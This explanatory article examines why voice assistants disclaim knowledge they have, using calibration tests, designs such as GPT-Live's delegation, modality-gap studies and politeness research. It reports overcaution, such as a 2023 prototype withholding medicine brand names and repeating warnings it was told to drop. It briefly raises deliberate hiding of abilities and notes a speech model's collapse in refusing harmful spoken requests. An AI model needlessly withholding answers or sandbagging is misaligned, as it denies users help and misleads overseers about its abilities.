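# Performed humility in conversational voice models: why they may disclaim knowledge they have

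## What performed humility means and how voice assistants are built

A voice assistant performs humility when it professes doubt or ignorance regardless of whether it can answer correctly. The assistants covered here run on large language models, the software behind text chatbots, and talk with people through phones, smart speakers and telephone lines. Suppose a man making bread asks his voice assistant why dough rises so slowly in a cold kitchen. The assistant replies that it is really no expert on baking and that he might do better to ask a baker. He tells it to try anyway, adding no information about baking, and it correctly explains that yeast ferments sugar more slowly in the cold and so gives off less of the gas that makes dough rise.

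No published study appears to have directly measured this behaviour in the voice assistants people use, so it is still an open question whether they behave this way, how often, and why.

### Words of doubt and what they are worth

Speakers can express doubt by hedging, disclaiming or abstaining, and they often combine these. A hedge, such as "I think it's the cold" or "it's probably the yeast", weakens a claim while still making it, so the listener gets an answer and a reason to be less sure of it. A disclaimer, such as "I'm no expert", is a statement about the speaker's own lack of knowledge or standing. If an answer follows, the listener gets that answer plus a remark about the speaker. In an abstention, such as "I don't know", the speaker declines to answer. Researchers call this over-refusal when the system could have answered.

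A language model produces "I'm no expert on baking" the same way it produces any other sentence, by choosing likely next words given the conversation so far. This process does not guarantee that the sentence reflects how well the model answers baking questions, though training can make such statements more accurate. Researchers call a system calibrated when the confidence it expresses agrees with how often it is right. Testing is needed to determine how well calibrated a given assistant is.

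A performed disclaimer can also be true. "I'm not a doctor" is true of every language model, whether the next sentence gives the right dose of a painkiller or a dangerous one. The issue is whether the words of doubt vary with the system's chance of being right. If the system attaches the same disclaimer to every answer, listeners can't use it to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

A working test for performed humility has three conditions: the system disclaims knowledge, it answers correctly when someone requires an answer, and it disclaims knowledge no more often on questions it gets wrong than on questions it gets right. The bread exchange meets the first two. No single exchange can show whether the third is met, because it concerns a pattern over many questions.

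Suppose an assistant can correctly answer 90 out of 100 questions. It disclaims knowledge on 40 of them, but gets 36 of those right when a tester makes it answer. It gets 54 of the other 60 right. Accuracy is 90% in both groups, so hearing "I'm no expert" doesn't help the listener judge whether the answer will be correct. Now suppose an equally knowledgeable assistant disclaims only 12 questions and would get 3 of those right, while it gets 87 of the other 88 right. Its accuracy is 25% with the disclaimer and almost 99% without it, so the disclaimer is very informative.

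Real systems could easily fall in between. In the last row below, the assistant disclaims far too much but still disclaims wrong answers more often than correct ones.

| Assistant (90 of 100 right in each case) | Right when it disclaims | Right when it does not | Correct answers it disclaims | Wrong answers it disclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer tells nothing | 36 of 40 (90%) | 54 of 60 (90%) | 36 of 90 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
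| Disclaimer informs | 3 of 12 (25%) | 87 of 88 (99%) | 3 of 90 (3%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Excessive but still informative | 32 of 40 (80%) | 58 of 60 (97%) | 32 of 90 (36%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The assistant in the last row does not meet the strict test for performed humility because its disclaimers carry some information. Its users would still hear 32 needless disclaimers, or lose 32 good answers if the assistant abstained each time. Counting only the disclaimers attached to correct answers would not distinguish this over-caution from the first case.

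The test is harder to run properly than the arithmetic suggests. The tester has to repeat the question without giving a hint, and has to allow for luck, because a random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. A capable system also makes few errors. If an assistant gets ten questions wrong and disclaims four of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of disclaiming wrong answers runs from about 12% to 74%, which is nearly useless. The tester therefore needs hundreds of questions, or deliberately hard ones.

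Differences between topics can also make an assistant look better calibrated than it is. An assistant that disclaims every medical question and no geography question will look well calibrated overall if it is worse at medicine, but its disclaimers don't help users tell which medical answers to trust. The comparison has to hold within each subject as well as across subjects.

### Three designs

Where a disclaimer comes from depends partly on how the developer built the assistant. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the three designs the company has shipped in ChatGPT.

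The oldest design is the cascaded system, in which one model transcribes the user's speech, a text model writes a reply to the transcript, and a third model reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. Replies are slow because each step waits for the one before, and the transcript loses most of what a voice conveys. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) lists tone and pacing among the cues that these systems ignored. However, the design makes disclaimers easier to study. Every "I'm not sure" exists as text before anyone hears it, so a tester can see that the text model wrote it. Developers still build such systems, and OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends the design when they want to inspect or change the text between stages.

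A single speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio. Developers commonly build one by training a text language model, called the backbone, further on sound. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode was of this type. It replied faster and kept details of speech that transcription loses, but it still took turns with the user. A small separate program, the turn detector, used silence to detect when the user had finished, so a pause for thought could make the model start talking too early. The software developer Willison (2026) observed in April that ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a "much older, much weaker model" than the text product did.

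GPT-Live, which OpenAI released on 8 July 2026, makes two changes. First, it is full-duplex, meaning that it listens while it speaks. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to talk, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool, so it doesn't need a turn detector. Second, it passes questions that need a web search or careful reasoning to a stronger model in the background (GPT-5.5 at launch). The voice model keeps the conversation going in the meantime and works the result into its speech when it arrives.

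Neither idea was new. DeepLearning.AI's article *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* cites Moshi, a full-duplex speech model that the laboratory Kyutai introduced in 2024, and a system from Thinking Machines Lab that paired a conversation model with a reasoning model behind it. OpenAI brought the combination to a mass audience.

The handoff works roughly as follows. When a call begins, the server opens a session with the background model and loads the conversation so far, so that it is ready when needed. During the call, the voice model determines when to call the background model. The developer gives the voice model a list of what the background model can do, and the template in OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* also includes an instruction not to guess the result while waiting. The background model then reasons or searches and returns its findings to the voice model, which puts them into speech.

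All three designs remain in use. By late October 2026, users with the right plan and settings could choose between Live, Advanced and Standard, which transcribes speech before answering, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*. A researcher could ask all three the same spoken question, but their underlying models also differ, so a difference in how often they disclaim knowledge would not by itself show that the design was responsible.

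### Whose knowledge counts

Here, a model "knows" something if it answers correctly and reliably when required to. This is easy to check in a cascaded system, because the text model writes both the disclaimer and the answer, and a tester can type the question in directly to rule out a bad transcription.

A speech-to-speech model may get a spoken question wrong even when its backbone language model can answer the same question in text. Researchers call this difference in performance the modality gap. If the speech model then disclaims knowledge of the subject, the disclaimer is accurate for speech, even if the backbone could answer in text.

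Delegation goes further and splits the knowledge between two models. Suppose a caller asks GPT-Live whether two medicines are safe together, and the background model could answer but the voice model could not answer alone. If the voice model says "I'm not certain" before delegating the question, this is accurate about the voice model but misleading about the assistant as a whole. If it never delegates, the caller hears the assistant disclaim something it could have answered. This looks like performed humility from the outside, but the fault is the decision not to delegate.

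If the answer has already come back, the voice model has it, and the same words need another explanation. This can happen in ordinary use. OpenAI's delegation guide gives developers one channel for results that the voice model should speak and another for facts that it can hold silently and use later. Even on the first channel, the voice model does not read the text word for word, because OpenAI trained it to paraphrase. A paraphrase could add a hedge that the background model never wrote, or drop one that it did. A developer can test for this by comparing the text sent to the voice model with what it says aloud.

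An assistant's voice model and the model that supplies its knowledge may also come from different companies. When OpenAI opened the voice model to outside developers in September, it let them connect a background model of their choice. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) mentions both its own GPT-6 Astra and models from other companies.

OpenAI includes delegation in some of its safety assessments and leaves it out of others. In the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the release, the tests of harmful replies ran with delegation switched on, to match what users get. The company considered the voice models without delegation when it judged whether they posed severe risks, such as helping with biological weapons. A study of performed humility needs to consider both the whole assistant and the voice model alone. The whole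 assistant matters to the listener, who cannot see which model failed to help. To explain what the voice model said, the tester also has to know what information it had received when it spoke. Testers can observe this in the developer version of GPT-Live, which reports each delegation as it happens.

### How a model learns to talk about itself

Language models learn how to speak in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of writing, and its weights are adjusted when it predicts badly. It picks up facts this way, along with the habits of the people who wrote the text, including how they admit ignorance. A pretrained model continues documents but doesn't reliably act as an assistant, so instruction tuning trains it further on example requests with suitable replies. If many of those replies open with a disclaimer, the model will learn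 to open with one. Developers then commonly train the model on human preferences, which they collect by having people compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. In the classic version of this method, a second model learns to predict those choices and scores new replies, and the assistant's weights are adjusted to favor replies that score well. If raters like modest replies, the assistant will give more of them, whether or not the modesty is warranted. It is hard to tell from outside which stage matters most for GPT-Live, because OpenAI describes its training data only in outline, as public material from the internet and material from partners, users and human trainers.

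### Cases on record

The available cases from assistants in public use are anecdotes. The closest to systematic evidence is a study of a research prototype that is now old. In *User Interaction Patterns and Breakdowns in Conversing with LLM-Powered Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and colleagues (2025) connected ChatGPT 3.5 to an Amazon smart speaker in a cascaded design and asked 20 people to talk with it in the summer of 2023. The participants pretended to be ill and asked for medical advice, planned an afternoon in Edinburgh, and debated whether universities should have their own police.

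The assistant usually answered general medical questions and added a warning. When participants asked for particular medicines, it gave a warning instead of an answer 15 times. Participants moved on in 9 of those cases and repeated or reworded the question in the other 6. One of those 6 wanted the name of a cough syrup to ask a pharmacist for. The assistant first replied that no single brand suits everyone and that the pharmacist could advise. After the participant asked twice more, it listed Mucinex, Robitussin and a pharmacy's own product, and recommended consulting a pharmacist.

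The bread exchange is close to that but not quite the same, because the first request was for a specific brand to ask about, while the one that succeeded was for "some brand names", which is easier to grant without seeming to prescribe. Mahmood and colleagues studied the style of the replies and did not score them for correctness, so the second part of the test is only half met and the third is not addressed. They did code refusals, warnings about the limits of AI, and answers framed as opinion with words like "I think" separately.

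In the Edinburgh task, by contrast, the assistant answered specific questions, such as those about directions or opening hours, with plain instructions 97 times. An unaided language model of 2023 may well have been less reliable on a museum's opening hours than on brand names of cough syrup. If so, whether it withheld an answer depended more on the subject and the stakes than on its chance of error. Nobody checked the answers, so this is a guess. Mahmood and colleagues attribute the withholding of brand names to OpenAI's alignment and usage policies. The researchers had instructed the model not to repeat its warnings within a conversation, but it kept doing so, and one participant complained that half of every reply was advice to see a doctor. Mahmood and colleagues report that OpenAI's own voice interface, newly released at the time, also repeated warnings, though they give no counts.

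The clearest anecdote from a public service involves an assistant disclaiming an ability rather than expertise. In January 2025 a writer called 1-800-ChatGPT, OpenAI's telephone line, and published an edited transcript as VICE's *Did You Know?*. When asked whether the caller could change its voice or accent, the assistant said it could not change its voice during the call. When told to mimic a New York accent, it agreed and did so, very badly by the writer's account. On a charitable reading, the first reply was strictly true because an accent is not a voice. The assistant also gave the stock line "I'm not a doctor" and declined to name a disease from a description of leprosy, but the call did not establish that it could have made the diagnosis.

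The assistant was often overconfident elsewhere in the same call. It gave a wrong address for a brewery without any sign of doubt, and it assured the caller that the 15-minute allowance was only a guideline, some minutes before warning that time was running out. One call cannot show whether understatement or overconfidence is more common, but it does show that the same assistant can understate an ability and, minutes later, confidently state something false.

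### Four views

There are four main views of this behaviour. The first is that the hedging is accurate, because voice systems know less than the text models people compare them with. The second is that models have learned to speak this way from people, who often play down what they know. The third is that developers are responsible, through the replies they train for and the instructions they write. The fourth is that false modesty is rare and the usual fault of these systems is overconfidence.

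Each of these four views can be right about some assistants and some subjects. They differ on whether the model has the knowledge it disclaims, whether it expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong, and whether listeners reward a modest voice. A separate hypothesis is that the model deliberately hides its abilities to bring about some result.

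## The view that the hedging is accurate because voice systems know less

On the first view, a voice assistant that hedges about what it knows is being accurate. Recent products support this view well, because for much of 2026 the model people talked to was weaker than the one they typed to.

### Voice products and the models behind them

When Willison asked ChatGPT's voice mode in April 2026 for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, it answered April 2024. Willison thought it was a model from the era of GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship of 2024. A model can be wrong about its own cutoff, but other users' impressions were also consistent with an older model. Willison quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said that Advanced Voice Mode would "fumble the dumbest questions" while OpenAI's best paid coding model could spend an hour restructuring a whole code base. Willison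 had mostly stopped using voice mode for brainstorming because the model was so old and weak. He thought many people assume that the AI they can talk to must be the smartest one. An assistant that told those people they would do better to type the question would have given them accurate and useful advice.

GPT-Live narrowed the gap in July. OpenAI's developer page for the model, *GPT-Live 1*, gives its knowledge cutoff as 31 July 2025. That is four months before the cutoff that *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* lists for GPT-5.5, the background model at launch. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, up from 45.3% for Advanced Voice Mode. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, the score rose from 0.7% to 75.2%.

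Those scores come from GPT-Live-1 at its highest reasoning setting with help from GPT-5.5, so they don't show how much the voice model knows by itself. The only hint in the system card is that OpenAI skipped its tests of whether the voice models could speed up AI research, saying they are "less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking across several intelligence evaluations". The card doesn't give the size of the difference, and delegation to GPT-5.5 hides much of it from the user.

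How much knowledge the hedging hides depends partly on the user's subscription plan. At launch, free users got a smaller voice model that could call only GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast version, and not the slower version that reasons at length. As of December 2026, according to OpenAI, subscribers to Plus and higher plans talk to GPT-Live-1.1, while free users and subscribers to the cheaper Go plan talk to GPT-Live-1.1 Quip.

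Anthropic's Claude has gone through a similar change. Until late July 2026, Anthropic sent every spoken question to Haiku, its smallest model, to keep replies fast. Engadget's *Claude's voice mode just got smarter* judged that Haiku handled simple questions well enough but could struggle with complicated ones. MacRumors' *Claude Voice Mode Gains Opus and Sonnet Model Support* (2026) reported that voice mode now also supports the larger Sonnet and Opus models and lets users switch models mid-conversation. The more capable models come with paid plans, according to Anthropic's *How to choose between voice mode and dictation*, so the old gap may persist for people who don't pay. Google's Gemini Live is harder to classify because *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* mentions its continuous conversation and its camera and screen sharing, but does not name the model that answers.

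### What speech training costs

A speech model can have less knowledge than the backbone it is built on. Developers usually add an encoder, which turns sound into numerical representations, and an adapter, which fits those representations to the backbone. Training the combined model on speech can then overwrite some of what the backbone had learned.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models*, separated the loss caused by speech training from the loss caused by hearing a question instead of reading it. They put the same questions to the underlying text model in typed form (T1), to the speech model in typed form (T2), and to the speech model in spoken form (T3). The drop in performance from T1 to T2 is the loss from speech training, called catastrophic forgetting, and the drop from T2 to T3 is the loss from spoken input.

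The questions came from VoiceBench, a collection of seven tests that exists in both text and audio. The text model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 82.81 overall. Qwen2.5-Omni, the speech model paired with it, scored 78.60 on typed questions and 75.08 on spoken ones, so it lost 4.21 points to forgetting and 3.52 to the spoken form. LLaMA-Omni did far worse. Its backbone scored 81.43, while the speech model scored 74.26 on typed questions and 37.51 on spoken ones, a loss of 7.17 points to forgetting and 36.75 to the spoken form.

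The overall score exaggerates how much LLaMA-Omni lost in knowledge, because it is an average of the seven tests and one of them measures refusals of harmful requests. LLaMA-Omni's score on that test fell from 98.46 with typed requests to 11.35 with spoken ones. That fall alone accounts for about a third of the 36.75 points. The test called SD-QA, which asks general-knowledge questions, is a better guide:

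| Speech model | Backbone, typed (T1) | Speech model, typed (T2) | Speech model, spoken (T3) | Forgetting (T1 − T2) | Loss from spoken form (T2 − T3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 68.45 | 61.39 | 58.23 | 7.06 | 3.16 |
| MiniCPM | 68.45 | 63.11 | 50.72 | 5.34 | 12.39 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 58.24 | 51.17 | 35.71 | 7.07 | 15.46 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 76.59 | 57.87 | 39.69 | 18.72 | 18.18 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 22.25 | 11.39 | 9.31 | 10.86 | 2.08 |

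Every model in the table lost at least ten points in total, but the main cause varied. Most of Qwen2.5-Omni's loss on these questions came from forgetting, while most of Qwen2-Audio's came from the questions being spoken rather than typed. A sixth model, Freeze-Omni, avoids forgetting because its developers left the backbone's weights unchanged. It still scored only 53.45 on spoken knowledge questions, while its backbone scored 64.92 on typed ones.

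Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, trained eight speech models on about 1,600 hours of synthetic spoken requests, using four backbones and two fine-tuning methods. On average, the speech models did 25% worse on spoken questions than their backbones did on typed ones. The paper attributes 8.79% to forgetting during fine-tuning and about twice as much, 16.46%, to the spoken form of the questions.

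These losses are sizeable, but better training or design can reduce them. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni further on about 67,000 examples to reproduce its text counterpart's answers to typed and spoken requests. Its spoken knowledge score rose from 58.23 to 60.94, closing a little over a quarter of the gap with the text model. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed the design instead, giving the backbone a transcript of the question and a compact summary of how the speaker sounded. This input is close to the text the backbone originally learned from. The resulting model had the smallest modality gap of those compared, after only about 1,000 hours of training audio.

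All these measurements come from open speech models, most with eight billion parameters or fewer, and the testers scored written answers. The companies that make the big commercial assistants have published nothing equivalent. A ten-point gap in Qwen2.5-Omni makes a gap in GPT-Live plausible, but its size can't be inferred from these results.

### Puzzles, misheard names and quick replies

The size of the gap also depends heavily on the task. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Omni two sets of questions in both text and speech: SpeechMMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), which has reasoning puzzles. They also tried a cascade, which gave the model a transcript of the speech.

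| Qwen2.5-Omni receives | SpeechMMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 73.49% | 72.7% |
| Speech | 70.24% | 59.9% |
| Transcript of the speech | 59.23% | 67.4% |

The model scored about three points lower in speech than in text on academic subjects, and nearly thirteen points lower on puzzles. Most of the puzzle gap came from one type, in which the model has to follow a chain of statements about who is lying and who is telling the truth. Accuracy on those fell from 89.6% in text to 52.0% in speech, about what random guessing would give. There was no gap on navigation puzzles.

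Transcribing the speech first recovered more than half the loss on BBH but made performance on SpeechMMLU much worse. Transcription errors may not explain the difference, because Hsu and colleagues checked a sample and found fewer wrong words on SpeechMMLU (3.28%) than on BBH (4.65%), where the transcript helped. Cui and colleagues noticed, however, that Whisper, a widely used transcription model, became less stable when a recording contained both a question and its answer options. The transcript also changes the format in which the model receives the question, and Hsu and colleagues' comparison does not separate the effect of that change from the effect of transcription errors. So a cascade does not reliably preserve the text model's abilities, though it can come close. Xiang and colleagues cite a VoiceBench score of 79.06 for a cascade built on the same text model as LLaMA-Omni, which scored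 37.51.

The layer-by-layer part of the study suggests that the loss happens late in processing. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the internal representations of a spoken question and its typed version become similar in the middle layers, and the difference appears in the last few, where the model settles on an answer. Out of 1,000 puzzles, the model got 233 right only in text and 107 right only in speech. In those last layers, it favoured the correct answer more strongly with typed input for the first group and with spoken input for the second.

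A voice model that mishears a name may well retrieve facts about the wrong thing. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) found that some speech models convert spoken words into text internally, although nobody trained them to transcribe. After one model heard "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the researchers could decode the word "London" from its middle layers. Models that did more of this transcription tended to do better at completing spoken facts, but the transcripts sometimes contained mishearings.

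Transcription models make such errors too. In tests by Cui and colleagues, Whisper got about 4% of words wrong on audiobook readings and about 14% on a more varied collection of recordings. OpenAI warns on its help page that background noise, overlapping speech and microphone settings can affect ChatGPT's speech recognition.

Suppose a caller asks about Celebrex, an arthritis painkiller, and the assistant hears Celexa, an antidepressant. The assistant has good reason to doubt which drug the caller named, and it could settle that by asking the caller to confirm the name. If it said "I'm no expert on medicines" instead, the caller would still get an answer about the wrong drug and have no way of noticing.

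The need to reply quickly also limits voice systems. Uberti and Malkani point out that people in conversation respond to each other within a fraction of a second, and older designs lost some of that time waiting for the turn detector to decide that the speaker had finished. Someone reading a screen may tolerate twenty seconds of reasoning, but on the telephone that is a long silence. Developers have responded by using smaller models, as Anthropic did with Haiku, or by reducing the reasoning before each reply.

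Using a smaller model can reduce a voice system's knowledge more than speech training does. Wang and colleagues found that the half-billion-parameter version of the text model Qwen2 scored 22.25 on typed general-knowledge questions, while the seven-billion-parameter version scored 64.92. Less reasoning probably hurts performance most on problems with several steps and much less on simple recall. Delegation eases both limits, and a voice model waiting for a result can accurately say "I don't know yet."

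### How much doubt the gap justifies

The gap is real, but a weaker model can still know common subjects very well. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 81.09 on spoken questions and its text counterpart scored 83.74 on typed ones. The effect of cold on yeast is in many cookbooks and was well known long before April 2024, so neither an old cutoff nor a modest loss from speech training gives an assistant much reason to disclaim knowledge of it. An assistant whose doubts reflected the measured gap would hedge a good deal about last month's election result or a long logic puzzle read aloud, but hardly at all about baking.

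The size of the gap also matters less than how often the model is right. Qwen2.5-Omni's score of 58 on spoken knowledge questions would justify a lot of hedging, but so would the text model's 68. On these figures, the voice model should express doubt somewhat more often than the text model, perhaps on ten more questions in every hundred, but it should not add a disclaimer to every answer.

A defender of the first view could reply that "I'm no expert" means less expert than the best system available, and that in April 2026 ChatGPT's voice mode fell short of that system on nearly every subject. This is fair, and probably the best case for a general disclaimer. But a disclaimer on every answer is uninformative even when it is true. Advising listeners to type the question instead would at least tell them what to do.

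The knowledge gap also can't explain what the model says unless something connects the model's weakness to its words, and ordinary speech training may not do that. Wang and colleagues trained their speech model to reproduce the text model's answers. This training could pass on the text model's confidence along with its answers, leaving a speech model that sounds just as sure but knows less. The researchers did not count hedges, so this is only a guess, but the same loss of knowledge could produce overconfidence as easily as modesty.

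In principle, a model could learn to hedge when its attention is spread widely over a question. Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni spread its attention much more widely over spoken questions than over typed ones. In the last layers, 90% of its attention typically covered almost four times as many tokens (the small units in which a model processes its input) when the question was spoken. But among spoken questions, the spread did not clearly separate right answers from wrong ones, so a model that relied on it would tend to hedge whenever someone spoke to it, whether or not it knew the answer.

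The developer could also connect the model's hedging to its limits, by training the model on its own mistakes or by telling it what those limits are. Willison's voice model could state a cutoff date, presumably because OpenAI had given it one in some form. In that case, training or instructions would produce the modest wording, and the gap in knowledge would be the developer's reason for wanting it. This brings the first view close to the third.

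A tester could check whether the disclaimers reflect weaker knowledge by asking one speech model the same questions in typed and spoken form and counting its disclaimers. If they do, the model should disclaim more in speech, mostly on questions it answers correctly only in text. ChatGPT allows a rougher comparison between its older voice model, Advanced, and its newer one, Live. Live should disclaim less if the disclaimers reflect weakness, although the two models also differ in training. This comparison is possible only until 11 December 2026, when OpenAI retires Advanced.

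## The view that the hedging is a manner of speaking learned from people

On the second view, the assistant has the knowledge it disclaims, and its modest wording is a habit learned from people. A baker with thirty years' experience may begin with "I'm no expert, but" and then explain yeast well. A model that has learned from many such speakers could begin the same way. This would explain disclaimers on easy subjects such as baking, which a small gap in knowledge does not explain.

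### Why people hedge when they are sure

The best-known explanation is politeness. In their 1978 theory of politeness, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson assumed that people want others' approval and the freedom to act and think as they please. Correcting someone, or giving unrequested advice, threatens one or both of these wants. "I think it might be the cold" threatens them less than "It's the cold" does. In their account, regardless of how sure speakers are, they soften their words more when the listener has power over them, when the two are not close, and when the act is a bigger imposition.

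Geoffrey Leech's modesty maxim, from *Principles of Pragmatics* (1983), fits the disclaimer better. The maxim describes a tendency of polite speakers to praise themselves as little as possible and to belittle themselves instead. "I'm no expert" belittles the speaker without weakening the claim that follows. A cook who calls an elaborate dinner "just something I threw together" follows the same maxim, and guests who know the convention don't take the remark literally.

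People also hedge to protect themselves. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review research showing that confident speakers persuade at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who hedged holds up better. People hedge more to a manager, teacher or parent, and more when the consequences are serious, as with a bad financial decision. The 2023 smart-speaker prototype that kept adding warnings to its medical answers behaved much as this research would predict a person would. OpenAI's policies could have produced the same warnings, so the case doesn't show whether the second view or the third is right.

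A hedge can also leave the other person room to disagree. Psychologists call this conversational receptiveness, and hedging is one of its markers, along with acknowledging the other side and stressing points of agreement. A writer can soften a comment considerably in this way without changing its judgment. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, had a language model rewrite comments from a Reddit forum telling a poster that they were in the wrong. The rewrites were on average 1.5 standard deviations more receptive, and they kept the original verdict 97.9% of the time.

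### Human manners in text models

Text models pick up some of these habits. Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of certainty and doubt in several kinds of writing, including news, books and Reddit comments, and found that the mix varied by kind. They then gave six commercial models exam questions. Expressions common in the writing tended to be common in the models' answers too, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. The researchers could not tell whether the models had trained on those particular texts.

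They also posed 250 trivia questions to the same models in different roles, such as an employee answering a boss or a citizen answering a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models either did not say how sure they were or said so in only one form, as words or as a number. Under a strict hierarchy, they almost always said how sure they were, often in both forms. The questions were the same, so the difference came from the social setting. However, Ulmer and colleagues tracked confident expressions as well as doubtful ones, so the increase may include assurances as well as hedges.

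Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave three models the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages and asked for an expression of certainty or doubt with each answer. In Japanese, where speakers commonly use "I think" and "maybe" by default, 59% of the expressions from OpenAI's GPT-4o were weak. In Mandarin, 80% were strong, compared with 53% in German and 42% in English. GPT-4o's accuracy was almost the same in Japanese (77%), German (78%) and Mandarin (76%), so differences in knowledge don't explain this pattern.

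The prompts required an expression every time, so the result shows which words the model chose but not how often it would hedge unasked. The prompts also contained sample phrases from native speakers of each language, so some of the national manner may have come from those samples.

Models copy people's other manners badly. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) compared how people and models replied to the same social situations. The models relied heavily on what Brown and Levinson called negative politeness, which means minimising the imposition on the listener, even where people preferred to build rapport. Hedging is a standard tool of negative politeness, which is some reason to expect models to hedge too much. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of taarof, the Persian etiquette of ritual offers, refusals and self-effacement,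 in which leading models defaulted to Western directness and fell more than 40% short of native speakers. A model trained mostly on English seems to learn mostly English-speaking manners, which call for less modesty than some others do.

### A model trained only on Classical Chinese

All of those models had been through instruction tuning and, usually, training on human preferences, so their way of speaking could have come from that training. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, ruled this out by training a small model from scratch and stopping after pretraining. The model had 318 million parameters and learned only from Classical Chinese, the literary language that China used from antiquity into the early twentieth century. Its training text was 1.56 billion tokens of histories, Confucian classics, Buddhist and Daoist scriptures, medical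 works and poems, with every English letter and Arabic numeral removed.

Classical Chinese suited the purpose partly because nothing in the collection covers the modern world, so a question about the internet is certain to be unfamiliar. The language also has many stock phrases of doubt. Chen and colleagues listed plain denials of knowledge ("do not know", "have not heard"), humble formulas ("this foolish minister", "dare not say"), rhetorical questions ("how could one know?") and evasions ("some say", "not necessarily"). They had the model continue each prompt 30 to 50 times and counted how often the phrases appeared.

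They repeated the count at seven checkpoints, copies of the model saved at successive stages of training. Averaged over the seven, the rate of phrases of doubt was 8.3% on familiar questions and 3.5% on unfamiliar ones. A well-calibrated speaker would express more doubt on the unfamiliar questions. Chen and colleagues call this the humility paradox and trace it to the sources, in which an official often opens with "this foolish minister does not know" and then gives a detailed, confident answer. The model had learned the formula as part of how such answers begin. An unfamiliar question matched no such pattern, and the model made something up. For example, when the researchers asked what bitcoin is, it wrote about the ritual jades that feudal lords presented to the king.

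The model's probabilities did differ between fact and invention. Chen and colleagues measured its perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, on 92 real historical events, 92 invented ones, and 92 that attached a fictional act to a real event (for example, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents the art of flying). Perplexity averaged 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixtures. This gap grew during training, while the rate of doubtful phrases on unfamiliar questions varied between about 2% and 8% with no trend.

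Chen and colleagues call the humility result only suggestive. Their test compared the familiar and unfamiliar rates at each of the seven checkpoints and gave p = 0.023. If the checkpoints were independent and there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about once in 43 tries. But the checkpoints are successive snapshots of a single training run, so they provide close to one measurement, not the seven the test assumes. The researchers also did not correct for running several tests.

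The counting method adds to the uncertainty. A keyword search can't distinguish a minister's polite claim of ignorance from a sentence saying that a general does not know the road, and the published rates combine all the phrases. The researchers also did not check whether the answers to familiar questions were correct, so the result shows doubt about familiar subjects, but not necessarily doubt in correct answers.

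Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on older English and Japanese models that had also had no assistant training. Four sizes of GPT-2, trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, hedged about 4% of the time whether or not the question was familiar. Three Japanese models, trained on Wikipedia and web text, hedged at most 0.7% of the time. GPT-4o, by contrast, chose mostly weak expressions in Japanese. The kind of text may matter more than the language, since an encyclopedia states things flatly in any language. Chen and colleagues go further and conclude that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model hedges. However, their eight models also differed in size and vocabulary, and nobody tested the claim directly by retraining the Chinese model without the ministers' formulas.

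Even if the paradox is real, the rates of hedging are low. The Chinese model used no hedging phrases in the great majority of its answers to familiar questions. Pretraining can teach a model these phrases, but it would not by itself explain an assistant that disclaimed knowledge in every other reply.

### Doubt in the sound of a voice

Speech offers other ways to express doubt. Martins, Pisaia and colleagues (2026), in *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition*, cite earlier research that found doubtful speakers typically take longer to start, pause more, talk more slowly, end on a rising pitch, and speak more quietly or less steadily. Their own system, which detects hesitancy in recorded answers, measures such signs directly and counts silences of 0.15 seconds or more as pauses. They distinguish uncertainty, a state of the speaker,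 from disfluencies such as "um", which are events in the sound. People don't always say "um" when they are unsure, and they sometimes say it while looking for a word in a sentence they are sure of.

Recordings of conversation are full of these signs, but edited writing contains few because writers and editors take them out. A speech-to-speech model trained on such recordings can therefore learn human hesitation directly, whereas the text model in a cascaded system receives only what the transcript preserves. Martins and colleagues warn that automatic transcripts are an unreliable guide to fillers, so a tester who reads transcripts of a voice assistant could miss much of its hesitation. Synthetic speech, which researchers often use for training because it is cheap, will contain hesitations only if someone puts them in.

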